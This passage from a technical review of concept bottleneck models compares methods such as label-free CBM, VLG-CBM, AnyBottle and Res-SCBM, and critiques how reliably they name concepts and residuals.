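To reach a cap of five, training starts with a strong sparsity penalty and relaxes it until each class has about five weights on average. It then deletes the smallest weights to meet the cap exactly. The next table compares models under this cap, all using the same CLIP encoder. The random layer had 1,024 vectors for the CIFAR datasets, 4,096 for ImageNet and 512 for the birds.

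| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 67.55% | 29.52% | 18.04% | 25.37% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 24.27% | 41.97% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 52.88% | 31.35% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 59.74% | 60.38% |

Random vectors now do clearly worse, though their 67.55% accuracy is still far above the 10% that guessing would give. One reason is that the cap limits only the weights per class, so each class can pick its own five vectors, and 200 bird species can together use all 512. By a rough calculation, five fixed random directions in 512 dimensions cover about 1% of the squared length of a class's weights, while the best five out of 512 cover about 8%.

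Results also depend on the image network. With a ResNet18 on the birds, the random layer beat label-free CBM under the same cap and came within seven points of VLG-CBM's 75.79%. If an image network already separates the species well, almost any projection of its features will preserve much of that separation. A model that beats random vectors under a cap has therefore passed a useful check, but its names could still be wrong.

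The cap can also be unfair to models with a dense class layer. Yan and colleagues' method connects every class to every concept, so under the cap it could use only five concepts for all 200 species, and its accuracy fell to 3.63%.

The cap also lets readers see the whole explanation. *VLG-CBM* took bird models without a cap and deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, so someone who reads only the top five concepts in such a model may well miss what decided the prediction. The same test changed only 0.12% of the five-weight VLG-CBM's predictions.

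### Random strings and Roman law

In March 2026, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues extended the nonsense test in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained linear CBMs on 100 ImageNet classes with two unsuitable lists: 2,500 random strings, such as "qkfns", and terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "magistrate". Both models exceeded 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the probe.

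Tapli and colleagues point out that the two linear layers of such a model amount to a single one, and they conclude that it ignores its concepts. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a short list still restricts which single layers are possible. The restriction had little effect in their experiment because they used more random strings than the image features had entries (2,048), but it would have mattered a great deal with ten strings.

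The proposed remedy is to compute concept scores with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, which sets negative numbers to zero. Compared with the linear version, this lowered accuracy by about 25 points with an unsuitable list and from 88.0% to 82.3% with GPT-3's concepts.

The ReLU only partly closes the loophole. If $h$ is the ReLU's output, the concept scores are $W_2h$ and the class totals are $AW_2h$, again two linear layers in a row. If there are more concepts than entries in $h$, the class layer may be able to recover $h$ whatever the words mean. The 25-point drop presumably came from training, because teaching a network to imitate scores for nonsense does little to make $h$ retain information about the classes. Accuracy now depends on the list, so it is a better way to compare lists, but an individual score still need not match its name.

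To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues also train the class layer to imitate the probe's outputs, a technique called distillation. This raised accuracy to about 85.5%, but it also rewards the class layer for using any information in the concept scores that helps it copy the probe, whether or not the concept names describe that information. Tapli and colleagues say that such models need further checks for leakage.

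They also propose a test of a concept list that requires no training of a CBM. A vision-language model such as CLIP scores every concept for an image. The test standardises these scores, keeps the 100 highest and turns them into shares $p_j$ that add up to one. It then computes the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

and averages it over all images. If a few concepts stand out, $H$ is low. If all 100 have equal shares, $H$ reaches its maximum of about 4.61. The idea is that a suitable list should contain a few strong matches for each image. The table shows the results for CLIP and for SAIL, a newer vision-language model. The suitable list came from GPT-3 for ImageNet and from annotated attributes for the birds.

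| Concept list | ImageNet, SAIL | ImageNet, CLIP | Birds, SAIL | Birds, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

With SAIL, the test works well on ImageNet. An entropy of 3.660 corresponds to an even spread over about 39 concepts, and 4.504 to about 90. With CLIP, the test cannot distinguish GPT-3's concepts from Roman law concepts on ImageNet, and on the birds, Roman law scores as more suitable than the annotated bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe the separation as clear for every model they tried. Most methods for naming residuals use CLIP, so the test in its present form is of little help to them.

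Even with SAIL, low entropy only means that some concepts stand out, and they could be the wrong ones. Tapli and colleagues also used the test to clean a list of three-quarters bird attributes and one-quarter random words. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed by the test, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. Both figures are hard to interpret, because random removal should give about 25%.

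### Does CLIP detect the concept or the class?

Nonsense names can show that accuracy is poor evidence for a name, but checking whether a sensible name is correct requires images in which people have marked what is present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) used such images to separate two reasons for a high CLIP score. A photograph may score highly for "paw" because it shows a paw, or because it shows a fox and foxes have paws.

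They picked a concept that belongs to one class but not another, then compared three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. They repeated this ten times for each choice of classes and concept, sampling the images at random each time. MonumAI is a collection of photographs of monuments with labelled architectural elements.

| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
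|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the concept had the higher average CLIP score. Guessing would fail half the time, so CLIP did no better than chance on bird parts. On ImageNet, taking the concept away within a class lowered the average score by only 0.17, while switching to another class lowered it by a further 4.36. The score for a concept such as paws therefore depends far more on whether the animal is of a kind that has paws than on whether a paw is in the picture.

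CLIP may give a photograph of a bee a high score for "nectar", one of the words in Res-CBM, simply because it shows a bee. Such a score doesn't hurt classification and may even help, but it causes problems when someone reads it as a description of the photograph or tries to correct it.

Older CBMs have a similar fault even without CLIP. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of an image that showed a concept. The models still produced scores for the hidden concept.

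Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a remedy called CHILI. Like TextSpan, it starts by splitting CLIP's output into contributions from individual attention heads and image patches. It then keeps the contributions that come from the object itself and removes those that come from its surroundings. The team reports that CBMs built this way lose only a little accuracy.

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's scores with experts' labels for whole concept lists. RIVAL and AwA2 are image datasets of everyday objects and animals with labelled attributes. The last column gives concept accuracy after more training on a few labelled images per class.

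| Dataset | Concepts | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 312 | 75.84% | 24.43% | 63.53% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 95.63% | 58.85% | 77.48% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 90.14% | 49.02% | 81.13% |

The 24.43% figure is probably the share of a bird's actual attributes that CLIP ranks near the top. It can't be the share of correct yes-or-no answers, because most attributes are absent from most birds, and a model that always answered "absent" would score much higher. Whatever the measure, class accuracy on the birds was about three times concept accuracy. CLIP also tended to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts, so for a red bird with black wings it would favour "red wing".

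The extra training adds a small correction to CLIP's scores. One part compares the corrected scores with the experts' labels, and another makes the concept scores of images from the same class more alike. The second part makes good use of scarce labels, but it may reinforce the fault that Kazmierczak and colleagues found, because it encourages the model to give a fox the same score for paws whether they are visible or hidden.

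### Object detectors as a source of labels

*VLG-CBM* addresses the detection problem by replacing CLIP's scores with boxes from Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description. Grounding DINO searches each training image for the concepts GPT-3 listed for the image's class, and a box with enough confidence counts as a positive label. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never get a box, then trains a layer to predict the remaining labels from the image. It also trains on crops around single boxes, labeled only with the boxed concept, to reduce the influence of the background.

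This should remove phrases such as "loud music", which label-free CBM had kept, and probably "melodious song". But if the detector draws a box around the singing bird, "melodious song" would remain as a label for it.

The way it collects labels also leaks information about the class into them. Suppose two species have yellow beaks, but GPT-3 listed this feature for only one. Grounding DINO is then never run to detect yellow beaks on the other species, so every photograph of that species counts as an example without one. The layer learns to treat "yellow beak" partly as a sign of the first species. Checking every image for every concept would avoid this leakage, but would take much more computation.

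### Accurate predictions from inaccurate concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined LaBo, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. They gave all three models the experts' concept lists, so only the concept scores could be wrong, not the vocabulary. Good class predictions were a poor guide to the quality of the concepts.

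One of their measures is a concept's AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. AUC suits rare concepts because always answering "absent" scores only 0.5, the same as chance.

High AUC does not rule out leakage. In one illustration, a model has to tell men from women, and its score for "young" also responds to the name of a basketball team. The score may still rank young people above old ones, but it also carries information about gender that the name "young" doesn't describe.

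To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues order the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one with the true labels and one with the model's scores. If the model's scores predict the class better, they must contain something that the true labels don't. With $g_\ell$ for the difference in F1 and $F_\ell$ for the F1 score with true labels,

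$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(g_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_\ell$$

For example, suppose the true labels of one, two and three concepts give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the model's scores give 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88. The positive differences are 0.30 and 0.25, $Z$ is one third, and leakage is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure can be too strict, because a graded score for "red" may record how red a bird is, while the label records only that it is red. That extra detail could help identify the species and still fit the meaning of "red".

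A third measure, disentanglement, shows how close a learned concept comes to predicting only its own label. With four concepts, a "bangs" score that is equally informative about bangs and hair colour, but not about the other two, has a disentanglement of 0.5. If the score is informative only about bangs, its disentanglement is 1.

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested the same models again, along with a new one called VH-CBM. The table shows results for two of their four datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The last row shows VH-CBM with CLIP embeddings.

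| Model | CelebA, class F1 | CelebA, concept AUC | Birds, class F1 | Birds, concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all concept labels | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| VH-CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

On the birds, label-free CBM classified almost as well as a CBM trained on all the concept labels, yet its concept scores were slightly worse than chance. On CelebA it classified better than the fully labelled model, but its concept scores were much worse. This is the clearest evidence so far that a classifier can succeed even when its scores don't measure the concepts they are named after.

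VLG-CBM's detector-based labels worked well for birds but not elsewhere. Concept AUC was 0.62 for celebrities, 0.68 for pictures of simple 3D shapes and 0.50 for skin lesions. Object detectors find visible parts, but many attributes in those datasets are not objects with a clear outline.

Leakage can also hide missing concepts from the methods that search for them. According to one explanation that Sinha and Zhang report, leakage occurs because a short list forces extra information into the concepts it does have. Suppose a list of bird attributes lacks "hooked beak" but includes "talons", and CLIP gives hawks a high score for "talons" even when their feet are out of view. The class layer can then use "talons" in place of "hooked beak", which leaves little error to trigger a residual method's search for the beak.

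### A few hundred labelled images

VH-CBM uses human labels for a small part of the dataset. Debole and colleagues begin with 40 labelled images and add 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. That is 7% of the training images in the bird dataset and 0.71% in the 3D shapes dataset. In each round, people label only the concepts that the model predicts with the least confidence.

A Gaussian process then spreads these labels to the other images. It predicts a concept for a new image from labelled images with similar embeddings, and the influence of a labelled image falls with its distance:

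$$\kappa(f, f') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|f - f'\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are learned during training. An image at a distance of $\rho$ has about 61% of the influence of an identical image, and one at $3\rho$ has about 1%. The method doesn't use the text embedding of the concept's name, so it doesn't depend on whether CLIP places the word correctly.

VH-CBM had higher concept AUC and better calibration, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to how often a concept was present. Its average calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets, compared with 0.21 for label-free CBM and 0.80 for LaBo on the birds. Its disentanglement score on the birds was 0.56, below the 0.75 of the fully labelled CBM. Images of the same species tend to have similar embeddings, so the Gaussian process may still recognise the species and infer its attributes from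 that. AUC will not reveal this if the labels hardly vary within a species.

The approach is better suited to checking a residual's name than to finding one. If a method proposes "rough" for a missing direction, people could label each of a few hundred images as rough or not, and the AUC of the new concept's scores against these labels would show whether the name fits.

### Deleting a concept to see whether its name returns

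The most direct test of a naming method would start from a gap whose correct name is known. It requires a dataset with expert labels for each concept, such as the bird photographs:

1. Use the experts' concepts as the base bank. Remove one of them, say "hooked beak", along with any close synonyms, but leave it in the candidate bank.
2. Retrain the class layer and check that accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the other concepts already supply the information and there is nothing to find.
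3. Run the naming method. Record where "hooked beak" ranks among the candidates, and how well the direction it found separates images with hooked beaks from images without them, measured by AUC.
4. Run the method again with the full base bank, to see how often it would propose "hooked beak" anyway.
5. Repeat with every other concept.

In a candidate bank of 2,000 phrases, a given phrase lands in the top five by chance 0.25% of the time, so even a modest success rate would be informative. Many bird attributes overlap, so removing "black wing" may have no effect while "black back" remains. In that case, it would make sense to remove whole groups, such as all the black parts.

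None of the studies discussed here deletes a labelled concept and checks whether a method can recover it. Shang and colleagues had the necessary data, but they used their labelled attributes to compare accuracy, not to test recovery. *Concepts Worth Having*, by Debole and colleagues, left out methods that discover their own concepts because such concepts have no human labels to compare with. A deleted concept does have labels, so this test would avoid that problem. The closest precedent is BC-LLM's simulation with five known questions, but a language model wrote the candidates, so the simulation didn't test whether a direction in CLIP space leads to the right word.

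Recording both the rank and the AUC would help locate a failure. If the direction detects hooked beaks but the method names it "eagle", the search found the missing information but the matching to text failed. If CLIP's own score for "hooked beak" has an AUC near 0.5, as label-free CBM's concepts did on average on the birds, no method that relies on CLIP's text embedding can be expected to find the name. And if the method returns "hooked beak" for a direction that doesn't detect hooked beaks, the name is correct only by coincidence, and anyone who used it to correct the model would change something else.

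## 2025 to 2026: choosing concepts by the residual and naming them last

In Res-CBM and OpenCBM, naming problems can disrupt the search for a missing concept. Res-CBM pulls its vectors towards words during training, and OpenCBM searches only directions that already have a phrase. If CLIP embeds the right word poorly, or the bank doesn't contain it, both methods will probably select something else.

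AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues presented in October 2026, starts with a large pool of unnamed features, adds the ones that explain what the current bottleneck gets wrong, and looks for names only after it has finished choosing. Discover-then-Name, a method from 2024, also learned features before naming them, but it named its whole pool of 4,096 without regard to any task.

### A pool, a teacher and a residual

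The pool is the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 8,192 features. A variant of CLIP divides each photograph into patches, and the SAE represents each patch with 12 active features. A feature's value for the whole photograph is its highest activation on any patch.

AnyBottle also needs a teacher, a small neural network that predicts the classes from CLIP's full embedding. The teacher's accuracy serves as the ceiling, much as a linear probe's would. Before selection, Stammer and colleagues fine-tune the SAE for each dataset so that the teacher makes nearly the same predictions from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original embedding.

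The residual in AnyBottle is a gap in predictions, measured against the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels. Let $Y_T$ hold the teacher's output for every image and class, and let $C_S$ hold the values of the features chosen so far, plus a column of ones. Least squares finds the weights $W$ that best reproduce the teacher, and the residual is

$$R = Y_T - C_S W$$

Each round then adds one feature:

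1. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals.
2. In each image, mark the patches that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. Collect the features that are most active on those patches. Drop any that turn up in fewer than three images, and keep the 30 that are strongest and most widespread.
4. Score these candidates against $R$ and add the best one.
5. Fit the least squares again and retrain the bottleneck's class layer.

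Suppose the bottleneck has a feature for screens but cannot tell televisions from computers. The teacher's prediction of "computer" might depend on the keyboard, which the bottleneck ignores, so the candidates would come from the keyboard patches.

With $c_j$ for the values of feature $j$ on all images, the score in step 4 is

$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

Suppose four images have residuals of 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5 for a single class. A feature with a value of 1 on the first two images and 0 on the others scores $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. A feature with a value of 2 on the first image alone scores 0.6, because dividing by the feature's norm cancels the effect of its larger value. A feature equally active on all four images scores zero. An exact copy of a feature already on the list also scores zero, because the refit leaves $R$ orthogonal to every feature chosen so far, as in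 orthogonal matching pursuit.

Selection stops when no candidate passes the filters or scores high enough, or when validation accuracy comes within 0.1 points of the teacher's. It also stops after 10 or 20 rounds without improvement, or at a limit of 300 or 500 rounds. AnyBottle then goes back to the round with the best validation accuracy.

On four of the six image datasets, the first round uses a simple heuristic to add a feature for each class before the method uses the residual. For a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, these features could make up 102 of the final 166.

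In the last stage of training, the class layer receives only the first few features on the list, with the number changing at every step. The finished model can therefore use the features in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two features to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

### From 34 concepts to 447

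Stammer and colleagues also ran a version that picks features at random, which the table compares with the full method. The gap is the model's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Features, AnyBottle | Gap | Features, random choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds (10) | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines (15) | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
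| Animals and machines (20) | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers (102) | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions (7) | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |
| Average | 145 | −0.4 | 231 | −2.1 |

On average, removing the selection components lengthens the list from 145 features to 231 and widens the accuracy gap with the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The wider gap comes almost entirely from the skin-lesion dataset. On the other five datasets, both versions are within about 0.1 points of the teacher on average, and AnyBottle's advantage is its shorter list (85 features compared with 192). Random features can match the teacher if there are enough of them, just as nonsense phrases could match the phrases GPT-3 wrote.

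The residual score alone, without the preliminary filter or the restriction to overlooked patches, gave an average of 191 features and a gap of 1.3 points. On the dog breeds and the mixed dataset, it produced lists almost as short as the full method's.

The claim that a task needs few concepts is weakest for skin lesions, where seven classes required 447 features. That list is too long for most people to read and not far below the embedding's 512 entries. Fine-tuning the SAE mattered about as much as selecting features. With the original SAE, the gap was 12.4 points, so most of the missing information was not available in the pool until fine-tuning with the teacher changed the features.

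Because AnyBottle matches a teacher, it will look for a feature that reproduces any shortcut the teacher relies on, such as a ruler that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles. A poor teacher can also misdirect the search. In one test, which involved sorting sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, the teacher was a small language model that got only about 28% right. AnyBottle reached 43.8%, while a linear layer on all the SAE's features reached 70.9%. The pool held the necessary information, but choosing features by the residual against this teacher did not find it. A residual against the true labels would avoid this problem, although it would also include labelling errors.

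### The reruns of Res-CBM and label-free CBM

Stammer and colleagues reran four earlier methods, including Res-CBM and label-free CBM, on the same images. For label-free CBM, they kept the five filters but used GPT-4o-mini to write the phrases in place of the GPT-3 model, which OpenAI has retired. On every dataset, AnyBottle came at least as close to its teacher as Res-CBM and label-free CBM did. It used fewer concepts than any of the four methods on every dataset but one.

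AnyBottle's features also scored higher for consistency in 22 of 24 comparisons, meaning that the images that most activate a feature had more in common. A consistent feature should be easier to name, but the score does not take the name into account.

The three methods in this comparison each use their own image encoder and teacher, so their gaps to their teachers are comparable but their raw accuracies are not. Even so, a one-point gap below a strong teacher may be a better result than no gap below a weak one. The comparison is also uneven because AnyBottle used an SAE adapted to each dataset, while Discover-then-Name used its published SAE unchanged.

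The rerun of Res-CBM differs from the original in the number of discovery rounds, which it sets to $\min(2C, 64)$ for $C$ classes. This gives 14 rounds for the skin lesions, 20 for Imagenette and the dogs, 30 for the machines, 40 for the mixed dataset and 64 for the flowers. Stammer and colleagues attribute this rule to the Res-CBM paper, but that paper's supplement lists between 10 and 30 residual vectors. The rule would give 20 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, where Shang and colleagues used 10 and 15. Extra rounds should improve Res-CBM's accuracy and lengthen its list, so they affect the comparison of list lengths most.

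A more serious question is what the candidate bank contained. Stammer and colleagues describe it as the overlap of Visual Genome's terms with a general concept library and the ConceptNet neighbours of the class names. In the original Res-CBM, that overlap was the base bank, and the new words came from all of Visual Genome's nouns and adjectives. If the rerun used the candidate bank exactly as described, Res-CBM had few or no new words to discover. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against Res-CBM, whatever its merits as a test of AnyBottle.

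### Naming by experiment

Because the list is short, AnyBottle can put more effort into naming each feature. The nearest-text rule described earlier needs only a single similarity pass per feature. AnyBottle uses an agent called MAIA, a language model that can look at images and run experiments on the feature.

The agent starts from the photographs that activate the feature most. It then writes short programs that generate new images or edit existing ones, and measures how strongly the feature responds to each. It revises its hypothesis based on the results, for up to 25 rounds, then returns a label, a description and a rating of its confidence. It is instructed to find out whether the feature depends on shape, texture, colour, a part of the object or the background.

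Suppose a feature's top photographs all show red apples. A similarity pass returns "red" or "apple", whichever CLIP places closer. The agent can turn the apples green and generate a picture of a red car. If the response disappears for the green apples and remains for the car, the feature responds to red. This is direct evidence about what the feature detects, and it doesn't depend on where CLIP places the word. But an edit can change more than intended, so one picture is weak evidence.

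A similarity pass takes one dot product per phrase. The agent calls a language model in every round and often generates images too. At 25 rounds per feature, naming the 34 features for Imagenette takes at most 850 rounds, and naming the 447 for skin lesions takes at most about 11,000. Choosing features before naming them makes the method practical, since naming the entire pool of 8,192 would take up to 205,000 rounds.

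Stammer and colleagues ran a less thorough version than this description suggests. To save space in the prompt, the agent starts with a written summary of the top four images, not the images themselves. Its instructions also let it name a concept without running any experiment if the summary seems decisive. Stammer and colleagues did not have people check the names systematically, and they recommend doing so before relying on them.

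In one of their Imagenette examples, the agent gave a feature too narrow a name. It named the feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it seem to show the handle and trigger housing of a chainsaw. The feature responds fairly consistently to mechanical objects with a grip. An agent that tested only pictures of fuel nozzles would have seen strong responses and become more confident in the name. It needed pictures of other objects with handles to find the error.

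The mistake would matter to someone correcting the model. Imagenette has classes for both petrol pumps and chainsaws, so setting "fuel nozzle" to zero because a photograph showed no nozzle could remove evidence for a chainsaw.

### Labels from a multimodal model

A multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, can instead describe the top images without experimenting, which takes less computation. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) does this for the features of an SAE trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The multimodal model describes what in each top image helps to identify its category. A language model then condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores them higher if they are visible, distinguish the classes and are not shortcuts, such as details of the background.

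PCBM-ReD names concepts before selecting them. From the concepts that pass, a greedy procedure picks those whose text embeddings best reconstruct the image embeddings, skipping any that are linear combinations of earlier picks. The model then approximates each image embedding as a sparse sum of the selected text embeddings and discards the residual. A linear layer predicts the class.

PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear probe and 83.4% for Res-CBM. When it was not trained on labels, its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of CLIP's on every dataset, so the sum of words evidently preserves almost everything CLIP uses to classify.

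PCBM-ReD discards the SAE features after the multimodal model labels them and uses the text embeddings of the labels instead. If a label is wrong, its embedding replaces the feature's original direction. AnyBottle keeps the feature, so a wrong label misleads the reader but doesn't change the prediction.

Scoring for visibility should remove names like "melodious song", and the check for shortcuts should remove many backgrounds. But the filter removes only words, so the image embedding still contains the background. If "pond" is no longer in the list, the procedure may describe a pond by putting more weight on nearby words that remain, perhaps "webbed feet". The shortcut would then still influence the prediction under a more acceptable name. Asking the multimodal model for features that identify the category adds to this risk, because it encourages the model to describe the object even when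 the SAE feature responds to the surroundings.

### How much a model relies on the unnamed part

Naming a residual is only worthwhile if the model uses it. In October 2025, Debot and Marra proposed a way to measure this for any model that has named concepts and an unnamed side channel. They compare the model's normal prediction $\hat{y}(x)$ with the prediction $\hat{y}_0(x)$ that it makes when the side channel no longer depends on the image, for example because its average over the training images has replaced it. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images on which the two agree:

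$$\mathrm{SIS} = \operatorname*{mean}_x\ \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}_0(x)\big]$$

If 600 of 1,000 photographs keep the same predicted class, the score is 0.6. The number of classes affects how to read the score, since two unrelated sets of predictions can agree half the time with only two classes.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as concepts. These concepts contain everything the task needs, yet even models flexible enough to compute the sum from them relied on the side channel. A large contribution from an unnamed part therefore does not prove that a concept is missing. The answer may have been easier to learn there.

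Debot and Marra also tried a technique from Res-CBM meant to encourage the use of concepts, but it raised the score only slightly. They propose penalising differences between the two predictions during training instead. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, this penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed variables to concepts such as "gray hair", which removed most of the need for new names. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

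Sometimes the side channel is necessary even though no concept is missing. A linear layer may be unable to combine the concepts it has, as with the black bears and white air conditioners earlier, so the side channel has to supply the combinations. This happened with linear models on the digit task, which were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. A search for the nearest word would return a name for such a combination, but a more flexible class layer would be a better fix.

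The score could serve as a first test before naming new concepts. In PCBM-h, for instance, one could replace the output of the unnamed layer with its average and count the predictions that change. If only 2% change, new names can explain few decisions. But a high score does not guarantee that a model is readable, because SIS does not detect leakage into the named concepts.

### Corrections that reach the residual

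One practical objection to an unnamed residual is that it keeps its old value when a person corrects a concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Res-SCBM), from October 2026, addresses this without naming anything. For each image, the model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores $z_c$ and the unnamed residual variables $z_r$, of which there are usually 20. If a person corrects all the concepts to $z_c'$, the expected residual becomes

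$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c' - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the model's predicted values, $\Sigma_{cc}$ contains the covariances among the concepts, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ those between residuals and concepts. If a single concept has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the residual, lowering the concept by 3 lowers the residual by 1.8. In the earlier example of keyboards photographed with cats, removing the cat would now also reduce whatever part of the cat the residual had encoded, provided the model had learned that the cat concept and the residual vary together.

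To test the design, the researchers shortened two complete concept lists. They kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts, and 9 of the 85 concepts in an animal dataset:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Same design without residual variables | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on the true concept labels | 84.9% | 76.2% |

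On the animals, Res-SCBM did much better than a classifier given the true values of all nine listed concepts, so the residual must supply information that those concepts lack. On the birds, accuracy rose above 90% after a person corrected all 22 concepts.

The covariance alone did not keep corrections effective. With 500 residual variables, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a version that used the joint distribution but was trained in the ordinary way. Adding a loss that penalizes wrong predictions after correction restored the effect, and corrections then worked about as well with 500 variables as with 20. The covariance can also be too small to matter, because a residual may correlate with a concept across images without covarying with it in the distribution for a single image.

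These results weaken the case for naming every residual if the aim is to let people correct a model. However, a person still can't inspect the 20 variables or notice that one of them responds to something irrelevant. The learned covariances show which concepts each variable is correlated with, and the researchers suggest using them to interpret the residuals but have not yet done so.

### A language model that kept its residual

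The largest attempt to route predictions through concepts is a language model, not an image classifier. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained with a concept layer from the start. Before the model predicts a word, this layer splits its internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

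The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, uses about three times as many unnamed learned concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the rest of the internal state. The three parts always add up to $h$, so the layer does not limit what the finished model can use as long as $\varepsilon$ stays. Randomly deleting $\varepsilon$ during training discourages the model from relying on it.

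Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual $\varepsilon$. The concepts then accounted for every prediction by construction, but capability fell so much that they put the residual back. After further training, the two concept parts supplied about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a prediction. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the named concepts' share is smaller.

This is evidence against trying to name everything, at least for a general language model. Even with tens of thousands of names and many more unnamed concepts, the model needed the remainder. Some of that remainder may have no name. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues restrict the unnamed concepts to combinations of 256 directions, far fewer than the internal state has, so part of $\varepsilon$ could be information that does not fit into those directions. A search for the nearest word would give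 that information a name anyway.
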